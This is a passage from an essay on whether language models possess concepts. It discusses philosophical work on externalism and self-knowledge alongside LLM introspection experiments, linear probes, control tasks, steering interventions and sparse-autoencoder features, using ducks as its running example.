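This does not show that models lack human concepts, since having them might help a model predict text. And where the behaviour came from matters only if behaviour is evidence of having a concept, rather than all that having a concept is.

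One way to restore the inference is to ask questions whose answers are not in the training text. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended. Asking about a popular mistake, such as the belief that a duck's quack does not echo, is not enough, because many websites correct it and a model could be repeating the correction. A model may also answer a new question by analogy with similar old ones, so the tester has to change the details that matter and see whether the answer changes with them.

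Researchers can do this more strictly when they control the training text. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences in which the verb came directly after its subject. These models could still choose the right verb when many words separated the two, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", so they had learned more than which words tend to be neighbours. In a similar experiment for DUCK, researchers might remove every passage that mentions ducks and ice together, then ask the model whether a duck could cross a pond that had frozen overnight. A model that answered well, and changed its answer when the ice was thin or the duck weighed as much as a horse, could not have copied the answer and would have had to combine what it had learned about ducks with what it had learned about ice.

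## What self-reports can show

One way to find out whether someone has the concept DUCK is to ask them. People usually seem to know what they are thinking, and a person who says "I'm thinking about a duck" seems better placed to know than an observer. But if externalists are right, a person's concepts depend partly on surroundings that introspection does not reveal. This may limit what people can know about their own concepts, and such limits affect what we can learn from a language model's statements about itself.

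### Moving to Twin Earth without noticing

Suppose someone moves Clara, a birdwatcher, to Twin Earth while she sleeps. Twin Earth has lookalikes in place of ducks. At first, her word "duck" still refers to the ducks at home. After she has spent years feeding the local birds and talking about them with her new neighbours, most externalists would say that it refers to those birds instead. Clara notices no change. If we asked whether she had recently used a different but very similar concept, she would say no, and she would be wrong.

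Philosophers call this slow switching. Paul Boghossian uses a case about arthritis instead of ducks in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989). He notes that the traveller might end up with both concepts, or the new one might replace the old, and he assumes replacement for simplicity.

Boghossian thinks we could know our own thoughts in only three ways, by inference, by inner observation, or on the basis of nothing. Inference does not seem to be the usual way. If you think that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, you know at once that you thought it, before the thought has affected anything you do. Inner observation will not reveal what a thought's content is if that content depends on the thinker's relations to things outside.

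Boghossian thinks it is too quick to conclude that Clara can never know she is thinking about ducks without first checking what is in the pond. Someone can know they are holding a dime without ruling out every imaginable counterfeit, because they only need to rule out relevant alternatives. The birds on Twin Earth are not a relevant alternative for most people, but they are for Clara if someone keeps moving her between the planets, and she can't rule them out by introspection.

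The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) sets out a version of Boghossian's argument that relies on memory. Applied to Clara, it goes like this:

1. If Clara has forgotten nothing, she still knows whatever she knew before the move.
2. She has forgotten nothing.
3. She does not know now that she was thinking about ducks before the move.
4. So she did not know it then either.

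Boghossian presents the conclusion as a paradox, since he does not seriously believe people are ignorant of their own minds. Critics reply that someone can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows he is looking at a barn may stop knowing it when he enters a district full of fake barns, even though he has forgotten nothing. Moving to another planet could undermine Clara's knowledge in the same way, which seems enough to block the first step. Burge instead rejects the third step. He thinks memory preserves the content of past thoughts, so Clara can still remember thinking about ducks.

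More ordinary switches may also happen. American and British English use "chicory" and "endive" for opposite salad leaves. An American who moves to Britain without knowing this might gradually come to use "endive" for the plant Americans call "chicory".

### Thoughts that make themselves true

Burge's main reply, from 1988, concerns judgements such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that ducks float." Clara cannot make this judgement without thinking that ducks float, so it is true whenever she makes it. The second-order thought, which is about her thinking, contains the first-order thought and inherits its content. Both involve DUCK on Earth and the concept of the local birds after the switch. So Clara cannot judge that she is thinking about ducks while thinking about the other birds, and she does not need to examine the pond to get this right.

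The reply covers only a few kinds of self-knowledge. According to the lecture notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004), Boghossian points out that judging that you believe something does not make it true that you do. The same goes for judgements about what you fear or what you were thinking yesterday.

Introspection also doesn't let anyone compare concepts across worlds. Clara can know that she is thinking that ducks float, but she can't tell by introspection whether she would have used the same concept on the other planet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists usually concede this. *Externalism and “knowing what” one thinks* (2015) argues that replies like Burge's show only that someone can know that she is thinking that water is wet, not that she can know what she is thinking.

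The guarantee that the judgement is true does not help a judge decide whether the speaker has the concept. Clara and her double on the other planet would both say "I'm thinking that ducks float", and both would be right, although only one of them would be using DUCK. The guarantee also holds only if the speaker is thinking. If Block's look-up machine printed the same sentence, it would have no thought to make the sentence true.

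### Inner speech and imagery

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2011 that people learn about their own thoughts much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting sensory evidence, though they have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech, mental images and sensations from inside the body. Prinz holds a related view, which fits his theory that concepts are copies of perceptual representations. He thinks that when we think, we are conscious only of sensory experiences, such as the sound of words in the head or the look of an imagined duck.

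If this is right, someone who reports thinking about a duck is interpreting a word or picture in their head, probably correctly in most cases. But the clerk who copies "duck" from one crate label to another could also hear the word in his head, and a picture of a duck could equally be a picture of a decoy. Psychologists have found that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. This gives Carruthers some support, but it does not show that we are usually wrong about ourselves.

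Pitt, in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, argues that thoughts have a feel of their own, over and above any words and images that accompany them:

1. People can normally identify their conscious thoughts directly, without inferring what they are.
2. They could not do this unless each type of thought had its own feel, which no other thought, sensation or image shared, and which made it the thought it is.
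3. So each type of conscious thought has such a feel.

This argument is appealing because, when you say "duck" silently to yourself, you seem to know at once whether you mean the bird or an instruction to lower your head, although the word sounds the same. Carruthers could deny the first step and say that you interpret the word from its context so quickly that you don't notice. Burge's reply casts doubt on the second step, because a self-verifying judgement needs no special feel to be true. Pitt might answer that making a true judgement of this kind is not enough to identify the thought.

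If externalism is true, the feel of a thought would not settle which concept a person has, even if Pitt is right. Pitt rejects externalism, but suggests that externalists should take the feel of a thought to settle only its narrow content. Clara's thoughts about the birds on the pond would then feel the same on both planets. Pitt also leaves open whether a given thought feels the same to everyone, so two people could not find out whether they share DUCK by comparing how their thoughts feel.

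### What makes a report introspective

Language models can fluently describe their own thoughts, but they learned from text in which people describe theirs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets conditions that a report must meet to count as introspective. The table gives three conditions based on this work and later criticism of it.

| Condition | A report that fails it |
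|---|---|
| It is accurate | A model outputs that it is thinking about ducks when nothing in its activations has to do with ducks |
| It depends causally on the state it describes | A model correctly outputs that it is a transformer, the usual type of language model, but only because its training included that sentence |
| It uses a route that outside observers lack | A model writes a paragraph about ducks and infers from the paragraph that it is thinking about ducks |

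Lindsey adds that a model must register a fact about its own state before stating it. Suppose someone stimulates a model's activations so that it is likely to output "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The report is accurate and depends on the state it describes, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself.

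Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a similar requirement in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be reliable and would use information that outside observers lack, but nothing in the system would represent the activations as its own states. Accurate reports therefore can't show that a model represents its states as its own. To establish that, a researcher would have to examine how the model produces the reports.

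Felix Binder and colleagues ran an early test of the private route in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on a record of what the first had done. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it had information about itself that the record did not contain. But Singh and colleagues note that a model could succeed by working out what it would do and reporting the result. Similarly, a person can find out whether they would call a coot a duck by imagining a coot and noticing what they are inclined to say. They learn how they classify coots without observing a concept.

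In another kind of test, researchers sort a model's activations into groups and ask the model to predict which group new examples will fall into. One version used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, such as a claim that Rome is the capital of France, and asked the model to predict how strongly its activations favoured the learned answer. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the two names in each claim, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time. The test therefore does not show that the model used a private route to its activations, because an outside observer could do as well without seeing them.

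### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment avoids this problem because the researcher puts the state there. It has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations when the prompt asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The remainder is a pattern for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials.
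3. On those trials, add the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model responds.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The text does not show whether the researcher has injected a pattern, so a model that relied only on its input would have to guess. A response counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, identifies the concept correctly and remains coherent.

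Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, scored hits on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. On 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. These figures make a hit fairly strong evidence that a researcher has injected something. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 trials without a false alarm would happen only about one time in twenty. Even with a 3% rate, a hit would be almost seven times as likely after an injection as without one. The absence of a hit would lower a 50% probability of an injection only to about 45%.

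Lindsey also checked for a general bias towards answering yes, and found that the injected patterns did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The pattern might instead have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey told the model to name any concept if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. It still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

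The failures show that a concept can affect a model's words without the model reporting it. After the pattern for oceans was injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model often lost track of the question and wrote as if the concept were in front of it.

In a further experiment, Lindsey set the model's reply to the single word "bread", which had nothing to do with the conversation. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the word, the model tended to accept it as intended. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the visible conversation. This is closer to ordinary self-knowledge, because Lindsey had not explained injected thoughts to the model.

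### Detecting something and knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. They counted detection and naming separately and left out incoherent replies.

| Model | Highest rate of detection | Highest rate of correct naming | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
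| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |

The models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had some access to the content, we would expect wrong guesses to be close to the right answer, as when someone who glimpses a duck reports a goose. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They attribute correct names to the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to talk about the injected concept.

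Several other results fit this account. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, but correct ones came later, in some conditions after more than 40 words. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, the detection rate hardly changed. Correct naming fell sharply for injections into later layers, but not significantly for injections into early layers, so an injection that continues during the reply can't explain all the correct answers. The effects of an injection might still persist after it stops. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that models asked about a concept injected into an earlier message retain information about which concept it was. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information could affect the output without the model recognising it.

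Even the detections may be less specific than they seem. At one setting, Qwen also reported on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections, and could not reliably tell the two apart even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer. This suggests that the models respond to anything unusual in their processing. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests have not demonstrated introspection, not that models are incapable of it.

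*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) complicates the view that models detect only that something is unusual. The researchers tested six models that accept both images and text, comparing how often each named the injected concept when asked about its thoughts with how often it did so under injection alone. Gemma-3-27B named the concept on 31.3% of trials when asked about its thoughts, but on only 3.3% under injection alone. The injection's general effect on the model's words therefore cannot explain most of its correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of injected concepts when asked but named only 3.3%, fewer than under injection alone. Perhaps some models have a route from the injected content to the report and others do not.

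What self-reports can show also depends on how strictly researchers grade the answers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the grader may also accept a closely related concept. That is reasonable for testing whether a model has any access to its states. But if a grader accepted "birds" or "geese" after researchers injected the pattern for ducks, a passing answer would not show that the model had distinguished DUCK from related concepts.

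### When the question changes the state

A judge might prefer to ask a model to rate how strongly it is in some state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings in eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations. At every turn, the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and compared the rating with the output of a probe for the same state.

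The researchers read each probe twice, once over the model's previous reply and once just before the model answered the rating question. Where the rating and the probe were clearly related, the earlier reading explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the later one 13.6%. Asking the question had changed the state, and a question about the length of the previous reply changed the probe readings by just as much.

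The ratings depended to some extent on the model's activations. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that a probe measured, the rating for that probe's state changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for that state than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

These models are fairly small, and happiness is a different kind of thing from a concept of ducks. The problem could be worse for concepts, though, because a judge has to mention ducks to ask a model how much it is thinking about them. The question itself would then make the model's activations relate to ducks, whatever they were like before. Concept injection partly avoids this problem because the question does not name the concept.

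### Where models' statements about themselves come from

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the origin of models' statements about themselves in Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers had published the training text and intermediate versions. The study covered 66 versions from the first stage of training, three later stages of OLMo 2, and about 90,000 outputs.

The text used in the first stage of OLMo 2's training contained almost no sentences in which an AI denies being conscious, but such sentences were common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose for the second stage. After training on these dialogues, the model described itself as an AI by default, and further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers suppressed its remaining claims to be conscious. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak,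 much of this self-description disappeared. This change had a larger effect than any rewording of the questions.

Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence of a speaker's inner states only if it is about that speaker and those states helped cause it. On this standard, a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim. So if a model outputs that it has no concepts and only predicts words, that is not a reason to think it lacks DUCK. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Tracing a sentence to its source also doesn't rule out that something inside the model now affects whether it produces that sentence. People learn the sentence "I have a headache" from others too, but they usually say it because they have one.

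Training can also change what a model takes "I" to refer to. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models, including gpt-oss-120b, on short dialogues that defined what they were. Before training, the models called an identical copy of themselves "me" in fewer than 1% of replies. This rose to 70% after training that identified them with their weights, and to 80% after training that identified them with their goal. Perhaps no correct answer existed beforehand, in which case the training taught the models a use of "I" and did not make their self-knowledge worse. Either way, we need to know what a model's "I" refers to before we can treat "I have the concept DUCK" as a report about anything in particular.

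### Does naming an injected concept show possession of it?

Suppose a researcher injects the pattern for ducks, and the model reports an injected thought about ducks. The researcher obtained the pattern from a prompt containing the word "ducks", so the pattern may be linked to the word and little else. The model could then name the concept much as the stimulated model says "love". A correct report does show that the model has an internal state specific enough to lead to "duck" rather than "bread". A model with the concept DUCK would presumably have such a state, but so might a model that could only produce the word in suitable places.

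A judge could learn more by asking what the subject of an injected thought eats, or whether it can swim, before the model has named the subject. Once "duck" is in the reply, the model can answer from the word, and the questions become an ordinary behavioural test. If the model could reliably report, before naming anything, that the thought was about something that swims, and gave different answers after an injection of the pattern for bicycles, this would link the pattern to more than a word. It would still not show that the pattern was about ducks rather than their lookalikes on Twin Earth.

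Failing to name an injected concept is weak evidence that a model lacks it. Opus 4.1 missed most injections, although the experiment used words as ordinary as "bread" and "milk". To report a thought about ducks, a model needs the concept DUCK and must also represent the thought as its own. Infants and dogs can't make such reports, but this alone doesn't show that they have no concepts.

Ordinary self-reports can't separate two agents who, by stipulation, say the same things about their own thoughts. Injecting a concept's internal pattern into each agent might, because agents who respond alike to every bird and every question could still respond differently to the injection. Block's look-up machine would describe its thoughts exactly as Aunt Bertha describes hers, but a researcher would find no duck pattern in it to inject, only the word "duck" in a very long list of conversations.

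## What probes and interventions can show

A researcher has to find a duck pattern in a model before they can inject it. Finding one is fairly easy, because a network's activations carry traces of almost everything in its input. It is harder to show that the model uses the pattern, and that the pattern corresponds to ducks rather than to ponds or the English word "duck". A researcher can investigate this in four steps: train a probe, compare it with a probe trained on arbitrary labels, intervene on the activations, and then change the language and the context.

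### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 short texts, half of them about ducks, runs the model on each one and records the activation h at a particular layer. A linear probe then computes:

probability that the text is about a duck = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights with as many entries as h. To get w·h, the probe multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. The number b is an adjustment that doesn't depend on h, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number x into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

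Real activations often have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let w be (0.6, 0.8) and b be −1. If a text produces the activation (2, 1), then w·h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding b gives 1, so the probe's output is sigmoid(1), or about 73%. We can picture w as a direction in space. The further an activation lies along it, the higher the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is about a duck.

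The researcher then tests the probe on texts it wasn't trained on. If the probe is still accurate, the model's activations for texts about ducks have something in common. This rules out one kind of false positive, an agent that stores a separate response to each sentence about ducks and has no internal state that those responses share.

However, a good probe score is weaker evidence of a concept than it seems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A powerful enough probe could therefore learn to detect the property from the sentence alone. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can, because in terms of information there is no difference between probing for a property and learning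 to detect it.

That is good advice for measuring information, but someone judging whether a model has a concept wants to know what the model has done with that information. An encrypted encyclopedia contains as much information about ducks as a readable one, but it takes a reader more work to get at it. A linear probe can do very little of that work, which is a reason to prefer it.

### Arbitrary labels

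Even a linear probe can memorise, so *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared each probe with a second one trained on randomly assigned labels. For the duck probe, a researcher might toss a coin for each subject in the collection and give every text on that subject the same label. Texts about teapots and volcanoes might all get a "yes", and texts about violins a "no". No general property of the subjects explains these labels, so a probe has to memorise which subject goes with which label.

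*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. The table shows two invented duck probes and two real probes that Hewitt and Liang trained to identify a word's part of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
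| Duck probe A (invented) | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| Duck probe B (invented) | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
| Part of speech, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Part of speech, small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Both duck probes score 95% on the real labels. But probe A can learn almost any labelling, so its score may reflect the probe more than the model. Probe B does little better than guessing on the arbitrary labels, so the activations it reads must already separate texts about ducks from other texts. The comparison rules out the false positive in which the probe has learned to identify texts about ducks but the model has not.

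Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks important. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored slightly higher on the first layer of their language model than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe to memorise.

But low selectivity does not show that a model lacks the information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.48% on arbitrary part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gap made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. According to the paper, success on arbitrary labels may not come entirely from the probe. Activations encode the word the model has just processed, and the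 arbitrary labels depend only on that word.

Researchers can also design the comparison to test for a shortcut they suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The researchers then shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 of the original probes in the main analysis did better than their shuffled counterparts. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average gap was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Similarly, someone who suspected that a duck probe was detecting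 ponds could shuffle the duck labels among texts set at ponds.

### Removing and adding a direction

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond would not represent the word.

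The third step is therefore to change the activation and let the model continue from there. If w has a length of 1, as (0.6, 0.8) does, the researcher can remove it from an activation like this:

new h = h − (w·h)w

For the activation (2, 1), this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along w, since 0.6 × 0.8 and 0.8 × −0.6 add up to zero. The researcher can also add a multiple of w, which is called steering. Adding 3w to the original activation gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the probe's probability from 73% to 98%.

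If the model uses this direction to keep track of ducks, removing it should make its answers about ducks worse. For example, it might no longer continue correctly after "Because the bird was a mallard, its young were called". Its answers about geese, its grammar and its arithmetic should stay much the same. Adding the direction while the model reads about an unnamed bird should make it more likely to continue as if the bird were a duck. For comparison, the researcher should also test removing random directions of the same size, because any large enough change can damage a model's answers.

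Interventions rule out the false positive in which a model contains information but doesn't use it. Millière and Buckner report an example from grammar. Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about whether nouns were singular or plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been using the information.

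### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects these methods with philosophical theories of representation. On this account, a set of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
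- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about a particular input.

Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient. A successful probe shows that the activations meet the information condition. The use condition is harder to test because nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the activations, and they might use a different direction from the one the probe found. Harding therefore requires an intervention that reduces the information available to every plausible probe and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the system then performs worse, it was using the information.

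Harding measures information here by how certain a probe's prediction is, whether or not it is correct. By this measure, removing w completely can be the wrong intervention. In the example, it lowers the probe's probability of a duck from 73% to 27%, so the probe now predicts no duck with the same certainty as it had predicted a duck. Subtracting w only once gives the activation (1.4, 0.2) and a probability of 50%, which favours neither answer.

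Leaving everything else unchanged is also difficult, because one activation carries information about many properties. Harding considers a model choosing between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us." An intervention meant to erase information about whether the nouns are singular or plural might also damage the model's record of which noun is the subject. The model would then make mistakes for a different reason from the one the researcher was testing.

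Harding includes misrepresentation because a theory of what a system represents should help explain its failures. If a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, this may be because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test for the concept of a duck, a researcher might use a story about a decoy that fools a hunter. Suppose the model's activations represent the decoy as a duck, and the model predicts that it will fly away. If correcting those activations also corrects the prediction, the mistake came from what the model represented.

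*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of this account. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. The second objection matters more for concepts, because an agent with DUCK should be able to think about ducks whether it is naming birds, designing a pen or telling a story. A researcher could respond by removing the same direction in each of these tasks, and would have better evidence of a concept if the model then handled ducks worse in all of them.

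### A network that learned Othello

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. It still tended to produce legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

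The moves determine the board, so a flexible probe might have reconstructed the position by itself. Interventions provided stronger evidence. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that position. We would have no reason to expect this from a model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers place on representation. They say the models' internal states carry information, help cause the output, support familiar kinds of reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and result from a process of selection. But they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act.

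Othello, like mathematics, is a favourable case, because a list of moves determines everything about the board. No list of sentences about ducks is complete in this way. The experiment shows that predicting text can lead a network to keep track of something the text never describes, but not how often this happens with subjects less orderly than a board game.

### Other languages, pictures and misleading contexts

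A direction could pass the first three steps and still have more to do with the English word "duck", or with ponds, than with ducks. The fourth step is to present ducks in unfamiliar forms and to present things that resemble them. After training the probe on English texts, a researcher could try it on:

- French texts about ducks, and photographs if the model accepts them
- a description of a mallard that never names it
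- "duck your head", and a pond with only geese on it
- French texts about hoaxes, since "canard" means both "duck" and "hoax"

The best-known results of this kind come from a different method, the sparse autoencoder. A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen, but an autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large collection of directions, and approximates each activation by adding up a few of them:

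h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each z is how much of that direction the activation contains. For any activation, most of the z's are zero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something recognisable, which they call a feature. They identify a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to text in several languages and to photographs. It reached its highest values only when the input involved that bridge, though it sometimes responded weakly to similar bridges. It is therefore more specific than a feature for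 bridges or for famous landmarks.

In 2025, Tarng and colleagues reported an equally flexible feature for eyes. It responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. The response to the colon is harder to explain as tracking an English word than the response to several languages. The model might translate other languages into English internally, but the colon is not a translation of "eye".

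Steering also worked on the bridge feature. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weak evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because the value was so far outside the normal range. A more informative test would be to remove the feature and see whether the model could still answer ordinary questions about the bridge.

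### Features in networks that have learned nothing

If features reveal what a model has learned, they should be missing from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature and tried to identify, from that explanation, which words activated the feature.

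Heap and colleagues found that, in many settings, the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a check, they replaced the numbers representing each word with new random ones every time the word occurred. The explanations then did little better than chance, so the test could produce low scores.

One likely reason is that text already has a structure that a random network preserves. Whenever "duck" occurs, the same numbers enter the network, and they can leave a recognisable trace even after random processing. An autoencoder may then find a feature that responds to the word "duck", and that explanation of the feature will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about ducks.

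Heap and colleagues did find one difference, which was that features from later layers were less closely tied to single words in trained models but not in random networks. The paper also cites earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. So the finding shows that an accurate explanation is poor evidence that a model has learned anything, but not that all features are artefacts. It also shows that tests with other languages and descriptions are worth doing.

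In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in trained models. They trained autoencoders with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. These versions should have done much worse if the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder discovers a model's real features, but they did not.

| What the score measures | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
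|---|---|---|
| How well it reproduces the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well explanations fit its features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known properties | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely its features can edit the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because it concerns editing, which is a kind of intervention. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so they could check the answers. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the directions, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43%, and 99.9% when all the directions were equally common, so the method can succeed under the right conditions.

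One defence of features is that the partly random autoencoders still learned from a trained model. In one version, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so some learning was possible. But average scores don't show whether any particular feature is reliable. A researcher who finds one labelled "ducks" has a candidate for w and still has to put it through the other steps.

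### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers sometimes make the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. A simple algorithm might first decide whether a text is about a duck, then use the result to decide whether the thing described has feathers. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a text about a pebble and a text about a mallard, then copies the part of the activation that supposedly records "duck" from the mallard run into the pebble run. The same change in the algorithm would make it answer that the thing described has feathers. If the network's answers change in the same way as the algorithm's for many such pairs, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

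The difficulty is in choosing which part of the activation to copy. Researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activation so that separate parts line up with separate steps of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, some map will match any network to any algorithm for a task, given five assumptions:

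1. There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with text.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to correspond to the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

This happens because a sufficiently complicated map can run the algorithm itself. The activation contains all the information about the input, so the map can compute the required answer and then output an activation that makes the network produce it.

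Sutter and colleagues also found this effect in practice, even in networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person. The algorithm they tested works out the order in which the names appear and then chooses the person who isn't giving. With flexible maps, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random weights.

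The best reply is to allow only linear maps, which can only rotate or stretch the activations, because the proof does not work for them. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this result makes linear maps tempting to trust, but they have no principled argument for trusting them. There is also evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss.

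Another reply appeals to generalisation. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training. A map that had captured how the model handles names should have worked for new ones. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an older philosophical debate about whether a loose enough mapping would allow almost any physical system to implement almost any computation. They argue that the best way to explore which mappings to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction. This seems right for the duck probe too. If a researcher fixes w using texts about mallards and it then predicts what happens with eiders, in French and in photographs, its success is unlikely to come from a map that performed the computation itself.

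### Linear directions that the model does not use

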